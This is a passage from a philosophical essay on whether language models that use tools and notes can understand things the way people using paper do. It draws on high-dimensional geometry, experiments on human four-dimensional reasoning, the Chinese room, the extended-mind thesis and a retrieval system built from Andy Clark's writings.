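This is the *parity argument*. cfoster0 left the fourth step unstated, and most critics would look for a mistake there. The conclusion only removes one reason for saying that scaffolded models don't understand. A model that gives bad answers about 16-dimensional space doesn't understand it, however many aids we allow people. The argument is also about a single subject, whereas general understanding is the ability to take up new subjects.

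Ruthenis can hardly object to the third step, since he allows people pen and paper in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. His case against models must therefore rest on the planner he believes they lack, not on their need for files, so it depends on the fourth step.

### A ball that outgrows its box

Four circles of radius 1 fit into a square with sides of length 4, one in each corner, so that each touches its neighbours and the sides of the square. The gap in the middle has room for a small circle that touches all four. How big is the small circle, and what happens to it in more dimensions?

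If the middle of the square is at (0, 0), the four circles have their centres at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In three dimensions, a cube of side 4 has room for eight balls of radius 1, centred at the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. In n dimensions, there are 2ⁿ balls, centred at the points whose n coordinates are all 1 or −1.

1. Find the distance from the middle to the centre of one of these unit balls. By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Each coordinate is 1 or −1, so each square is 1, the sum is n, and the distance is √n.
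2. The unit ball takes up the last 1 of this distance. A central ball that just touches it has radius √n − 1.
3. Compare this with the cube, whose faces are all at distance 2 from the middle. The central ball reaches them when √n − 1 = 2, which happens in nine dimensions. In more than nine it sticks out.

| Dimensions | Unit balls | Middle to centre of a unit ball | Radius of central ball | Position of central ball |
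| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.41 | Inside |
| 3 | 8 | 1.73 | 0.73 | Inside |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 | Inside, as big as the others |
| 9 | 512 | 3 | 2 | Touches the faces |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 3 | Sticks out by 1 |

The drawing helps us choose coordinates and see why we only need to look along the straight line from the middle to the centre of one unit ball. The rest of the solution is algebra. There is no picture of the whole arrangement in 16 dimensions, and the two-dimensional one is misleading because its four circles seem to enclose the small one.

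Someone could follow every step and still find the result baffling, but one more calculation helps explain it. The middle of a face, such as the point (2, 0, 0, …, 0), differs from the centre of the nearest unit ball by 1 in every coordinate, so it is √n from that centre, just as the middle of the cube is. In two dimensions this leaves a gap of 0.41 between the middle of a side and the nearest circle, but in 16 dimensions the gap is 3. The unit balls are out towards the corners, which in 16 dimensions are 8 away from the middle of the cube, while the faces are still only 2 away. The central ball therefore bulges out through wide openings in the faces.

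A person who has got this far can deal with altered cases, which is what Hills asks of someone who understands why a thing is so. They can work out that the central ball never reaches the corners of the cube, because the corners are at distance 2√n from the centre and the ball extends less than half that far. They can also work out that in 16 dimensions the ball is smaller than the cube even though it sticks out, with only about a quarter of one percent of the cube's volume. They can tell without calculating that the ball sticks out further in 17 dimensions than in 16, so they would do well on de Regt and Dieks's test. They would probably use a computer to find what share of the ball lies outside the cube, which is about 3% in 16 dimensions. They still can't see the arrangement or turn it round in their mind.

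### What people can do without paper

People clearly can't picture a 16-dimensional cube, which has 65,536 corners and 524,288 edges. Psychologists have studied how people understand four-dimensional space, where a cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, and found that people do better than one might expect.

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, had five adults play a computer game in which they travelled along a corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angled bends. At the end, the player had to point straight back to the start, which was out of sight. In the four-dimensional version, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", their names for the two directions of the extra dimension. Red and blue tints marked these directions on the screen. The players could turn in any direction, so a stretch that had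 been "hot" of them could end up above or behind them. They practised at home for several weeks, and the program reported their error after each run.

Pointing at random gives an average error of 90°. A player who ignored one of the four stretches but handled the other three perfectly would be off by exactly 30° if all four were equally long. In a simulation with the game's varying lengths, such a player's error averaged 28°. Aflalo and Graziano therefore credited a player with four-dimensional ability only if the error was clearly below 28°.

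| Player | Runs in four dimensions | Minutes played | Average error, first ten runs | Average error, last ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° |

Four of the five players passed. They improved quickly at first, then stayed for a while at a level that three-dimensional reasoning could explain, and then improved again. Player 3 reached the final level by about the 30th run, and player 1 only after about 160. Player 5 stopped before improving a second time, so nobody knows whether more practice would have helped.

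Other experiments gave people no feedback. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews a virtual-reality study by Ambinder and others (2009), in which four adults watched slices of a four-dimensional relative of the tetrahedron, as if walking through it along the extra dimension. They then judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface. The true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. Ambinder and his colleagues concluded that the participants used visual imagery rather than algebra, but described the imagery as primitive and short-lived.

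Ranxiao Frances Wang, a co-author of that study, later pointed out that lengths and angles are one- and two-dimensional properties even when the object has four dimensions. She therefore asked three adults to judge objects' four-dimensional volume, and again their answers correlated with the true values. But researchers have disputed whether even this task requires representing four dimensions.

Wang also observed that players can solve Aflalo and Graziano's maze by algebra. A player could keep a tally of four numbers, one for each direction, and swap two of them with the right change of sign at every bend. The tally gives the way back without the player picturing a four-dimensional corridor. Aflalo and Graziano say they don't know what strategies their players used, so some may have done this algebra in their heads, as a mathematician would on paper.

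More recent results are also encouraging and hard to interpret. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed students two moving wire-frame objects in a virtual-reality headset and asked which one was keeping its shape. They discarded the data of one of the six students, who did little better than guessing. When the other five could move their heads freely, they were right about 97% of the time with ordinary cubes and about 90% of the time with four-dimensional ones. The researchers call this "3 1/2 D perception" because they have no evidence that anybody fully experienced four dimensions.

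People also differ a great deal. In a study that Ogmen and colleagues describe, 12 people had up to three hours to explore a four-dimensional cube and then had to steer between checkpoints around it. Eight succeeded, three did poorly and one dropped out. In maze experiments at Michael D'Zmura's laboratory at UC Irvine, every observer improved, but only two learned to account for all the kinds of rotation possible in four dimensions.

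These findings don't refute the first step of the parity argument. In studies with between three and a dozen participants, some people acquired a limited feel for four dimensions after hours of practice, and nothing suggests that this feel extends to 16. Ogmen and colleagues compare this with people who wore glasses that turned the world upside down. Those people learned to cycle through city traffic although the world generally still looked upside down to them, so a strange space doesn't have to look natural for people to perform skillfully in it.

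### How mathematicians manage

A thread on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, which 임은천 (2015) reposted as *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking*, opens with a joke in which an engineer, a physicist and a mathematician discuss how to visualise four dimensions. The engineer can't do it, and the physicist imagines ordinary space changing over time. The mathematician finds it easy to imagine n-dimensional space and then set n equal to 4. The solution to the ball problem uses the same method, but sets n equal to 16.

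Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, wrote one of the answers. He mentions that most of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, and connects this with the law of large numbers. The first fact holds because shrinking a ball to nine tenths of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9 once for every dimension. In three dimensions, the smaller ball keeps 73% of the volume, so 27% lies in the outer tenth of the radius. In 16 dimensions, it keeps only 19%, so 81% lies in the outer tenth.

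The law of large numbers says that the average of many independent results tends to settle near its expected value. A point in a space of many dimensions can be treated as a long list of such results, one for each coordinate. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of their squares, which equals the average square times the number of coordinates. If that average hardly varies from point to point, nearly all the points lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, in a thin shell. Experience with averages is enough to make this obvious to a statistician who has never tried to picture a fourth dimension.

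Mathematicians do have intuitions about spaces of many dimensions, but they borrow many of them from elsewhere. *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?* quotes a writer on geometry who calls it a "dirty little secret" that geometers' mental pictures have at most three dimensions, even when the geometry has a million. The writer adds that such pictures are usually enough. A talk on high-dimensional spheres, published as a transcript by the education company Nagwa, compares purely analytic reasoning to flying through clouds on instruments, where a good pilot knows the aircraft's position without looking out of the window.

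*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay about the limits of language models, argues that people without tools aren't fully general reasoners either. Its example is seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, in which the board is three cells wide in each of seven directions and three marks in a straight line win. The essay says people find this game incredibly difficult to play in their heads without extensive training or tools.

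The board has 3⁷ = 2,187 cells. The winning lines can be counted by adding a border one cell thick all the way round, which makes the board five cells wide. Each winning line, if extended, runs into two border cells, and each border cell belongs to exactly one line, so there are (5⁷ − 3⁷)/2 = 37,969 lines. The same method gives (25 − 9)/2 = 8 for the flat board. As on the flat board, the centre lies on the most lines. It lies on 1,093, and each corner lies on 127.

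On paper, the game is easy for whoever moves first. Each cell has seven coordinates, each of them −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the first player takes the centre and the opponent replies in the corner where every coordinate is 1. The first player then takes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which threatens to complete a line through the centre, so the opponent has to block at (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Next, the first player takes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This threatens to complete one line at (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), through the centre, and another at (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the opponent can block only one of them. With a suitable choice of directions, the plan works against any first reply.

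Anyone can memorise this plan and carry it out without paper, but the same person would lose track in the middle of an untidy game, with 20 marks on the board and threats in directions they can't picture. They understand a good deal about seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe but can't play most positions in their head, a combination that the parity argument implies is possible.

The essay on generality suggests that when people judge a machine, tasks as far from ordinary human experience as understanding spaces of many dimensions perhaps shouldn't count. But if we exclude such tasks, we can no longer ask about general understanding, which by definition extends to domains unlike those already learned.

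### Who chooses the aids

René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat worked out the method of coordinates in the 17th century, and 19th-century mathematicians extended it to any number of dimensions. A scaffolded model gets its code interpreter and filing system from engineers. A critic could say that this is the relevant difference, since people understand 16-dimensional space because people made the tools for understanding it, while a model only uses the tools in its scaffold.

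But almost everyone who understands the ball problem learned about coordinates at school rather than inventing them. If that doesn't count against a student's understanding, being given a ready-made interpreter shouldn't count against a model's.

Who decides how to use the aid matters more. A student who is given the formula √n − 1 and asked for its value when n is 16 can write down 3, but may not know what the question was about, because only deriving the formula required understanding. An engineer can do the same for a model by building a scaffold with a special routine for every problem it will face. But a text editor or a code interpreter is useful for almost any task and contains no geometry. If a model with only an interpreter introduces the coordinates and writes the program itself, the engineer hasn't done the geometry for it. The objection therefore applies to scaffolds with problem-specific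 routines, but not to those that provide only general-purpose tools.

Invention matters again when the question is about general understanding, because a truly new domain has no textbook and someone has to devise the notation. People have done this many times, but mostly as a community over generations. Few individuals invent an aid as good as coordinates, so if we required a single model to do it, most people would fail the same test. The fair comparison for what humanity has invented as a whole is what a great many models could invent by working for a long time and keeping one another's results.

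### What practice leaves behind

Player 1 in the maze experiment pointed no better than chance at the start and was off by 16° at the end. The game stayed the same, so the player had changed. A critic can argue from this that people come to understand strange spaces by changing themselves, and that the aids only help them do it. A model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, however many notes it keeps.

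The evidence that practice helps is mixed. *Human comprehension of 4-dimensional rotation* reports an experiment in which people tried to turn a four-dimensional cube to a target position over five sessions. Their improvement was not statistically significant across the whole group (p = 0.077). It was significant among those who started on the day they watched the introductory video (p = 0.041), but a result found only in a subgroup is weak evidence.

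A defender of parity can reply that a model has changed too, only earlier. Its training text included a great deal of algebra and geometry, and its weights retain much of it. A student who learned coordinates last year and a model that learned them in training both bring that knowledge to the ball problem, and both still need to write out their work. This reply seems adequate for 16-dimensional space.

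The parity argument works less well for a subject that the training text didn't cover. A person can practise the subject, but the model has only its context window and its notes. Experiments are needed to find out whether notes can do for the model what practice did for player 1, because people's results with practice and paper together don't show what notes can do without practice.

### The picture before the proof

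In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things", What Do I Mean By That?*, John Wentworth (2025) tries to describe what language models seem to lack when he is feeling skeptical about them. If a map of the world were cut into small pictures and put in a bag, a person would put the map back together. On Wentworth's account, a model would leave the pictures unassembled. It could join three or four to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole map and wonder whether the continents had once fitted together.

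Wentworth's evidence comes from mathematical proofs, where he noticed that models would often define a symbol to mean one thing and later treat it as if it meant something else. Ideally, he would start with an intuitive picture of why a claim is true, then translate the picture into mathematics and check that the pieces follow. A proof written this way tends to be consistent because all of it describes the same picture. He compares models to people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, and makes a weak guess that such people would draw the parts of an animal in ways that didn't fit together.

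If he is right, the parity argument leaves out a relevant difference, which is that the person with paper has the whole in mind and uses the paper for details, while the scaffolded model has only details.

In 16 dimensions, however, the person doesn't have the whole in mind either. For the ball problem, the person has some algebra, a flat drawing of four circles, and a sense of when to distrust the drawing. The drawing is the only picture available, and it suggests a false answer. The border drawn round the tic-tac-toe board is also a flat picture, but it gives the right answer in every dimension. Knowing which picture to trust is a large part of understanding such spaces, and a person can't learn this by looking harder at the pictures.

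Pictures are still useful. Tao, as quoted in *Intuition and Mathematics*, defends "fuzzier" thinking, such as heuristic reasoning, alongside rigour. Philosophers haven't settled how much pictures can contribute to mathematical knowledge, and most of the debate is about diagrams in proofs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics*. Even if a picture proves nothing, it can suggest what to try, and a system without anything similar might need far more attempts.

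Wentworth's readers doubted that people are as coherent as his account requires. One had heard a video game player say that a certain building should go up as soon as possible, then seen the same player put it near the bottom of the building order. Another pointed out that millions of people looked at good maps of the world without thinking of continental drift, but a third remembered thinking of it as a child. Wentworth accepts that larger models put together larger consistent pieces. He answers that people can notice and repair an inconsistency without a bigger brain, though he says he isn't confident of this.

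Another reader suggested keeping the definition of every symbol on a pad that the model could add to but not erase. The scaffold would show the model the pad each time and have it check its latest output against the definitions. The reader didn't expect this to solve the problem. If it did, written notes could supply the consistency the model lacks, as they do for a student who keeps forgetting what x stands for. If the model kept misusing symbols with the definitions in front of it, Wentworth's diagnosis would be much more plausible. His observations are about 2025 models, so they would need to be repeated with newer ones before anyone relied on them. One commenter proposed a suitable test, in which the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names are mixed together and a model is asked to restore both proofs.

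### Understanding a space in part

The second step of the parity argument is that people can understand how 16-dimensional space works. This is easy to accept for the question about the central ball, but much harder to accept for everything one might ask about such a space. Mathematicians had used coordinates in eight dimensions for well over a century before Maryna Viazovska proved, in 2016, which arrangement of equal balls fills eight-dimensional space most densely. If understanding a space means being able to answer any reasonable question about it, perhaps nobody understands 16-dimensional space.

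The argument works without the stronger claim. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition requires a scope, which could be a set of questions about distances, angles and volumes in 16 dimensions. Many mathematics students would reach a fair passing grade on these questions with paper, but very few would without it. So for this scope, needing aids doesn't rule out understanding, and a scaffolded model that reaches the same grade has the same claim to understand. If the most we can say is that people understand "in part", we can say the same of the model.

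This weakens cfoster0's use of the example in a remark about whether scaffolded models are less general than people. The fact that people understand a few things about 16-dimensional space shows very little about their generality. The evidence for their generality is the number and variety of subjects they have taken up, and a comparison with models has to look at that range.

### Whether scaffolds help people at all

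In notes he labels "shower thoughts", the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks how much anything like a scaffold helps people to reason. He doubts the value of prescribed ways of thinking, though not of long-term memory or planning, for which people have dedicated brain regions. People don't seem to think in a fixed loop of perceiving, considering and acting. Education teaches them facts but in his view hardly changes how they reason, and courses in critical thinking have had little effect. Experts rely on well-rehearsed tricks, which they use as the situation requires. He therefore suspects that elaborate scaffolds won't help a model much either, and that its own abilities are the bottleneck. He asks to hear from anyone whose experience was different.

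Multiplying 47 by 86 is hard in Roman numerals, but place-value notation makes it easy for a ten-year-old. Coordinates made geometry easier in a similar way. Both aids give a person something to write down and reliable rules for changing it, without prescribing how to think. A code interpreter does the same for a model. Millidge's doubts are about the part of a scaffold that fixes the order of thinking, such as a rule that the model must always plan, then act, then review the result.

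Even so, his point limits how much paper can explain. Squared paper and a table of formulas are all a good student needs for the ball problem, but they won't help a small child. Most of the difference comes from the knowledge and ability each already has. If the same is true of models, a strong model should still do much better than a weak one on new problems when both have the same interpreter and notes.

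## Whether the model understands, or the model together with its tools

Suppose a model with a code interpreter correctly works out how far the central ball sticks out of its cube in 16 dimensions, and someone says that "it" understands the problem. "It" might be the network, the scaffolded model, or a larger system that includes the engineers who built the scaffold. A claim can be true of one of these and false of another, just as the student with the open book passed an exam she would have failed without the book.

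Decades before anyone built a scaffold for a language model, philosophers argued about a similar case, in which a worker has a book of rules and plenty of paper.

### The man in the Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass him sheets of characters. He uses a rulebook written in English to choose which characters to pass back, and the rules identify characters only by their shapes. He does not know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it. In one story, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the replies.

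The argument goes like this:

1. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese. He matches symbols by their shapes and follows rules.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program isn't enough to produce an understanding of Chinese.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. He thinks that brains produce understanding through their physical causal powers, that a computer would need equal powers to understand, and that no program can supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also attributes to him the broader conclusion that human minds are not computer-like information-processing systems.

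The best-known objection is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand the story. But they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the paper and the boxes, and that the system understands it.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

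The philosopher and logician Jack Copeland objects that this doesn't follow, because part of a man may be able to do something that the man himself can't. For example, part of your brain solves a hard mechanics problem when you stand on a moving bus, though you might be unable even to write the problem down. David Cole suggests that the man, by running the program, might create a second mind that shares his body but has its own beliefs. He would say no if you asked him in English whether he understood the story, but the answer would be yes if you asked in Chinese, and it isn't obvious why we should believe only the English answer. Daniel Dennett distrusts the example itself, because nobody could memorise such a rulebook or apply it by hand in a lifetime, so our sense of what it would be like is unreliable.

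Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that hamburgers are food, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese subsystem knows only this is the point in dispute, so he can't use it as a premise. His critics haven't shown that the system understands, either. They need some further reason, such as the quality of the answers, which anyone who agrees with Searle will reject from the start.

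### Where a scaffolded model resembles the room

In the Chinese room analogy, the model's weights match the rulebook better than the model matches the man. Both the man and the model use written material, but the man can't produce a sentence of Chinese without the rulebook, whereas a model can still write fluent prose without its notes. The man corresponds to the computer chip that multiplies the weights, and nobody expects a chip to understand the text. External memory corresponds to his scratch paper.

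In Schuurmans's proof, though, the model does have the role of the man in Searle's Chinese room. With a long enough tape, the system could run a program that answers questions in Chinese about a story. The model would only apply its 29 simple instructions and would never receive the story in a readable form, so it would not use anything it had learned about Chinese in training. If anything understood the story, it would have to be the larger system.

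Most scaffolds use a model for both clerical and expert work. The librarian's model did clerical work when it copied a number from the interpreter into its answer. Writing the program that counted the loans was expert work, because the model had to use what its weights retain about dates, records and code.

Searle's argument also covers tools. A code interpreter or a search engine is more program, and he would say that adding more program doesn't produce understanding. He says the same about a robot with a camera, because the man in the room would receive the images as more symbols. If the argument is sound, neither the model alone nor the model with its tools understands, so the argument gives no reason to say that a model fails to understand *because* it needs tools. If it's unsound, we can't use it to decide which of the two to credit with understanding.

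### Otto's notebook

When Searle moves the paperwork into the man's head, he assumes that its location doesn't affect whether anyone understands. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, make the same assumption but reach a very different conclusion.

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who made these measurements, found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no relevant difference between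 the implant and the button.

Their general rule is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would clearly count as part of thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle. It compares processes outside the head with those inside it, whereas the parity argument compares a model's aids with a person's.

Their main example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They add a twin whose brain and body are identical to Otto's but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street.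 The twin walks to 51st Street, so if beliefs are what guide people's actions, he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every written note as part of a person's mind. They list four features that make the notebook a clear case, and are unsure whether the last is necessary. The same features can also be applied as tests to the library's note about staff cards and to an ordinary web search.

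| Feature | Otto's notebook | The note about staff cards | A web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Yes | Yes, if the scaffold's search finds it each time | Seldom |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes | Often, after some sorting |
| He accepts it automatically | Yes | Usually | He shouldn't |
| He consciously endorsed it in the past | Yes | The model produced it, but whether it consciously endorsed anything is unknown | No |

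The note comes out rather well. Clark and Chalmers themselves expect the internet to fail on several counts for most people.

They also discuss the objection that real thinking has to be portable, something a person can bring to any situation. They partly accept this, but say that reliable access is what matters, and that brains also fail when people sleep or drink. They explain in a footnote that their names appear in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, with Clark first.

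### Being connected and being a part

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers confuse depending on something with having it as a part. A sailing boat depends on the wind, but the wind is not part of the boat. Otto likewise depends on his notebook, but it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his mind. On this view, which philosophers call embedded cognition, the mind is in the head but relies heavily on things outside it.

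Clark and Chalmers can ask what makes the head special, and answering by pointing to the skull would assume the conclusion. Vold and Schlimm (2019) set out Adams and Aizawa's answer in *Extended mathematical cognition*. Adams and Aizawa hold that mental states have meaning in their own right, which they call non-derived content. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers have conventions for using them, or because Otto interprets them. Adams and Aizawa allow that something outside a brain could have non-derived content, but believe that nothing actually does.

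Vold and Schlimm list several replies. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between borrowed meaning and a state's own meaning is coherent. Others say that some states inside the head may also have borrowed meaning, or that a process can be a thought as long as some of its parts have meaning of their own.

The criterion doesn't clearly favour a model over its notes. If the weights have only meaning borrowed from the human text they were trained on, neither the weights nor the notes meet the criterion, and there is no mind for the notes to belong to. If the weights have meaning of their own, an account is needed of how they acquired it, and whether a note that the model writes and later uses could acquire it in the same way.

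Another objection is that notebooks lack features of human memory. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they remember word pairs better if they made up the connection themselves. Wheeler (2011) replies in *In Search of Clarity about Parity* that the human brain shouldn't set the standard. He wants a scientific account of what makes something part of a cognitive system, wherever it is located, and would apply that account to brains and notebooks alike. Any account of memory would include storing and retrieving information in a way that suits the situation, but it need not include forgetting the middle of lists. Clark prefers to rely on our everyday sense of what counts as thinking. Wheeler doubts that this will work, since most people already take thinking to happen inside the body. If a protester stole an architect's plans, he argues, the public might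 cheer or be outraged, but nobody would think the protester had stolen part of the architect's mind.

Wheeler's standard suits models better than Clark's does, because a model has no skull to separate inside from outside. Its weights are a file that may well be stored on the same disk as its notes. A critic who wants to treat weights and notes differently therefore has to point to a difference in what they do. The weights shape every output, and training changed them all together, whereas a note has an effect only when the scaffold puts it in the context window.

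The philosopher Brie Gertler worries that the argument extends the mind too far. One step, as she reconstructs it, is that anything with the same causal role as a person's mental state is itself a mental state of that person. She argues that if we accept this, we will have to count as parts of a mind things we should be very reluctant to include. The worry is practical for scaffolded models, because a model with a search tool can reach most of the public web. If everything within reach is part of the system, we learn almost nothing from being told that the system knows some chemistry.

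### Barbara and the Dutch roll

Understanding a subject is a much greater achievement than having a belief about an address. Adam Toon (2015), in *Where is the understanding?*, points out that someone could accept that beliefs can extend beyond the head and still hold that understanding is entirely inside it. He argues that understanding is often partly outside the head.

Tom and Barbara are watching planes take off. Barbara is an aeronautical engineer. Both of them know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, but Tom doesn't see what it has to do with flying. Philosophers would usually say that Barbara "grasps" or "sees" the connection, while Tom only knows the facts.

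Tom then asks about Dutch roll, a motion in which a plane flying through turbulence swings its nose from side to side and rocks its wings. The equations fill a page of MIT lecture notes. Barbara remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but she can't connect them in her head. So she writes down simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane with arrows around its wings, and then sketches where the plane will be a moment later. Through this work she comes to see that a crosswind turns the nose left, which gives the right wing more lift and makes the plane roll left.

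Toon says we wouldn't hesitate to say that someone working on paper understands, even though some of her grasping and seeing is literal, done with her hand and eyes. He concludes that her understanding consists partly in what she does with the paper.

Toon rejects the objection that someone who needs paper doesn't really understand Dutch roll. He points out that when people need paper to do arithmetic, we say only that they can't do *mental* arithmetic, not that they can't do arithmetic at all. If we required understanding to be unaided, we might have to conclude that scientists understand much less of the world than we suppose.

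If Tom asked about a military jet with swept-back wings, Barbara could work out this new case, though again only on paper. Someone following a procedure by rote would be stuck. Her need for paper doesn't show that she is working by rote either, since a person can follow a memorised procedure by rote without paper.

One objection is that Barbara is only explaining something to Tom, or has forgotten the explanation and is working it out again. Toon answers that people can do some of their reasoning by writing, as they do in long multiplication. He adds that Barbara also pauses to picture a wing when Tom asks why planes fly. If every such pause meant that she was rediscovering the explanation, nobody would understand anything except while thinking about it.

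One objection to Toon's view is that Tom must also understand Dutch roll, because he has the address of MIT's online course. Toon admits that he has no exact boundary. But the course isn't easily accessible to Tom in the way Otto's notebook is to Otto, and Tom would need a long time to work through it. We are reluctant to say that someone understands a thing if they need that long to answer.

One of the journal's referees raised a more troublesome objection. Barbara may have a disposition to understand, which she exercises with the help of paper, and once she has finished, she understands it in her head and can throw the paper away. The paper would then be a condition for her understanding, like the oxygen in the room. Toon asks why we should assume that the drawings are ever copied into her head. It is just as fair to ask why we should assume they aren't, and an invented example can't settle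 the matter. With a real engineer, one could take the paper away as soon as she had finished and ask her about the swept-back wings. The same test is easy with a scaffolded model, because the scaffold can delete the working from the context window and ask the next question.

Toon doesn't claim to refute embedded cognition. Someone who thinks the mind stays in the head can say that Barbara's understanding is a hybrid of mental and non-mental parts. Toon thinks that even then, anyone studying her understanding has to study what she does with the paper.

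### Understanding through external representations

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski reach a similar position in "External Representations and Scientific Understanding" (2015) without appealing to grasping. They hold that a scientist understands something if she can correctly infer what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a biologist wants to know what would happen to the cod in a bay if fishing for herring stopped. She may be unable to follow all the effects in her head, but she can change a number in a simulation and run it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat this as extended cognition, in which the person and the external representation make the inference together.

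Their account explains how working with a simulation can teach people something new about the world, but it also raises a difficulty. A visitor who knew nothing about fish could change the same number and read the same result. If getting the right answer is all that matters, the visitor and the simulation understand the bay as well as the biologist and the simulation do. The biologist shows that she contributes something when none of the simulation's settings matches the question, and she has to decide how to represent it or notice that it can't be represented. A language model with an interpreter makes this kind of contribution if it writes a suitable simulation itself.

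Vold and Schlimm argue that symbols on paper can be part of mathematical thinking even by Adams and Aizawa's strict criterion. They start from evidence that how symbols look affects how people calculate. In a study by Landy and Goldstone, students made more mistakes in algebra when the spacing conflicted with the order of operations, for example when there was more room around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign. People are also quicker to judge that 42 is less than 53 than that 42 is less than 61, although 61 is further from 42. This is probably because the larger number in the second pair has the smaller last digit.

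These results show that thinking depends on notation, but not that notation is part of thinking, because someone who thinks the mind is entirely in the head would expect them too. The argument from history goes further. In the 16th century, algebraists who tried to solve *x*² + 1 = 0 arrived at the square root of −1, which none of them could interpret. The expression seemed useless, but they could calculate with it by the ordinary rules, and it helped them solve equations. Mathematicians later shortened it to *i*, and eventually found an interpretation using pairs of real numbers. Negative numbers have a similar history. People who already had subtraction wanted 2 − 6 to have an answer, so they wrote −4 and made up rules for it.

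Vold and Schlimm conclude that such symbols came before anyone had the thoughts they express, and that mathematicians found out what the symbols meant by manipulating them. Similarly, in non-Euclidean geometry, people deduced theorems from axioms they believed to be contradictory, and no contradiction appeared.

Adams and Aizawa could answer that the mathematicians' intentions gave the symbols their rules, so the symbols' meaning still derives from minds. That seems right about the rules but less convincing about their consequences, which surprised the people who had made the rules. A cautious conclusion is that writing can lead a thinker to new ideas. If so, when a model works something out in a file instead of producing the answer directly from its weights, that is no sign that it is merely retrieving information it already had.

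### Digital Andy

Clark has helped apply his own theory to a language model. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. An earlier project imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by training GPT-3 further on his writings. Digital Andy instead uses retrieval, without changing the model's weights.

Smart and colleagues collected 58 of Clark's publications, including seven books, for a total of nearly a million words. They split the texts into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A separate OpenAI model turned each paragraph and section into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and the researchers stored these lists in a database.

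When a user types a question, a program called the Digital Andy App does the following:

1. It has the question turned into 1,536 numbers in the same way.
2. It fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest, either 20 paragraphs or five sections.
3. It puts these pieces, the question and some instructions into one prompt, and sends it to GPT-3.5 with a request to answer as Andy Clark.
4. It shows the user what comes back.

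Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions and recorded one answer to each in four conditions, two with retrieval and two without. In one condition without retrieval, they gave GPT-3.5 the ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, and in the other, the same request to answer as Clark that they used with retrieval. They also compared the conditions on further questions, such as one about Clark's cat, Lolo.

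| Condition | "What is wideware?" (a term of Clark's) | "Who is Otto?" | Question about Clark's cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval, ordinary instruction | Did not know the term | Remarked that the name is Germanic | Failed |
| No retrieval, asked to answer as Clark | Correct | Correct | Failed |
| Retrieval of sections | Correct | Correct | Failed |
| Retrieval of paragraphs | Correct | Correct | Correct |

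The test was small, used one answer per question, and had the builders as judges, so it can't support fine comparisons. But the result in the second row surprised Smart and colleagues. GPT-3.5 must have picked up a good deal of Clark's philosophy in training, and asking it to answer as Clark was enough to bring out much of it.

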